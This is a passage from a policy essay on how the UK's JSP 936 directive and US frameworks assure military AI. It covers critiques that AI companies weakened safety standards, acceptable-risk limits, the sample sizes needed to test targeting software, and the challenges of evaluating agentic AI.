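Most public evidence about JSP 936 in practice comes from the UK Ministry of Defence itself. Its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published 11 months after the directive, lists 17 organisations that had appointed senior officers, including the Army, the Royal Navy and a steelmaker. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report still describes the work as at a "formative stage", and every senior officer's statement raised the need for qualified staff. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves, so they depend on experts whom the ministry has trouble finding.

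The report measures how well the ministry has organised itself. It doesn't count the systems that officials rejected, halted or referred to ministers, so it can't show whether the directive has prevented any harm. The ministry has also kept the detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk from the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of military AI ethics cards. Outsiders therefore can't check how teams reach their ratings.

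Outside assessments suggest that the rules are more developed than the methods for applying them. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight difficult areas, including managing evidence and working with human operators, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Their findings come from a close reading of the directive, so they are better evidence of likely problems than of actual failures. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the duty to monitor AI after delivery. A supplier might therefore have no obligation to help when its model's performance declines.

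In November, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The directive requires products made with AI to be labelled but excludes common office tools when the risk is low, so this practice may not break the rules. We can also infer little about weapons from it. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, raises broader concerns about secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards.

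The UK Ministry of Defence is meanwhile under pressure to move faster. In a June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders told staff that Britain must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" and promised to develop a legal and ethical framework. In October, Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) called for stronger safeguards as a new government pursued the same ambitions.

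### Have AI companies lowered the standard?

The American framework and the British directive both leave it to others to decide how much harm is acceptable. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have filled this gap with weaker ideas of safety.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk, thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of everyday life. A safety case then had a definite task, to show that a particular system in a particular setting met a limit that someone had already chosen.

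Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning, so that safety now means that a model follows human intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. They cite claims in company safety frameworks that models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", with no definition of a catastrophe or limit on its probability. Traditional safety engineers rate a safeguard by how often it fails when needed. The least demanding level allows a failure rate between 1 and 10 percent, and the most demanding requires a rate below one in 10,000. The crews who check the software's marks would need to reach only the least demanding level, but someone would have to prove that they did.

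Their second complaint is that companies test models on general tasks, even though safety depends on the setting. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular design against requirements for its use. The British letter of June 2026 gives this complaint some support by proposing tools that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tools could still be useful if each test matched the task, but a high general score would be poor evidence that a model can tell a bus from a truck in dust.

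Khlaaf and Myers West are right that nobody can show a system is safe enough without first deciding what "enough" means. Their account of what has been lost is less convincing when it comes to people near a target. The Pentagon's system safety standard deals mostly with accidents and lets officials accept even High risks, and the public had little say in either choice. Traditional methods also have not disappeared. The 2025 framework takes many of its definitions from that standard, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers recommends a hazard analysis based on Leveson's work. Fully restoring the old standards would protect crews and bystanders from more malfunctions, but it wouldn't limit civilian deaths from planned strikes.

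### The cost of waiting

The strongest reply is that delay also leads to deaths, which is the Pentagon's reason for speeding up urgent requirements. The British panel wanted the ministry's updated policy to consider the ethical risks of not using AI, as well as dangers such as trusting machines too much. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risks, and a country at war can't wait that long.

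But the claim that delay leads to deaths also needs evidence. It assumes that the new system is better than what crews use now, and showing this may take less testing than showing that the system meets a strict limit on errors. If crews without the software hit civilian vehicles in 5 percent of strikes, testers would need 59 trials without such a hit to be 95 percent confident that crews with the software do better. They would need about 3,000 such trials to show, with the same confidence, a rate below one in 1,000. A military could use the smaller test to justify temporary use while it completes the larger one.

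JSP 936 allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. A crew that misjudges a tractor makes one mistake, but a fault in shared software could make every crew's screen show the same tractor as a truck. Still, refusing any comparison could leave civilians exposed to a process known to be worse. A sensible compromise is to compare the overall rates and also set separate limits for tractors, buses and ambulances. The comparison would need figures for crews working without AI, which militaries have not published.

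Another reply, which is partly true, is that the old methods don't fit systems that learn. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the part of a program that fulfils it, and JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often prevents this. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, cause more difficulties. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines several assumptions that agents challenge, including that testers can specify a system's inputs, that its behaviour is repeatable, and that old test results remain valid. Its remedies include a bounded set of missions and constraints that a computer can enforce.

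These difficulties justify new ways of collecting evidence, but not a looser limit on harm. A limit of one wrong strike in 1,000 means the same thing whether a programmer wrote the targeting rules or a model learned them. This limit is harder to apply to an agent that plans a whole campaign, because people may disagree about which of its decisions caused a death. JSP 936 bars AI from uses where it is too hard to assure, whereas the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater danger.
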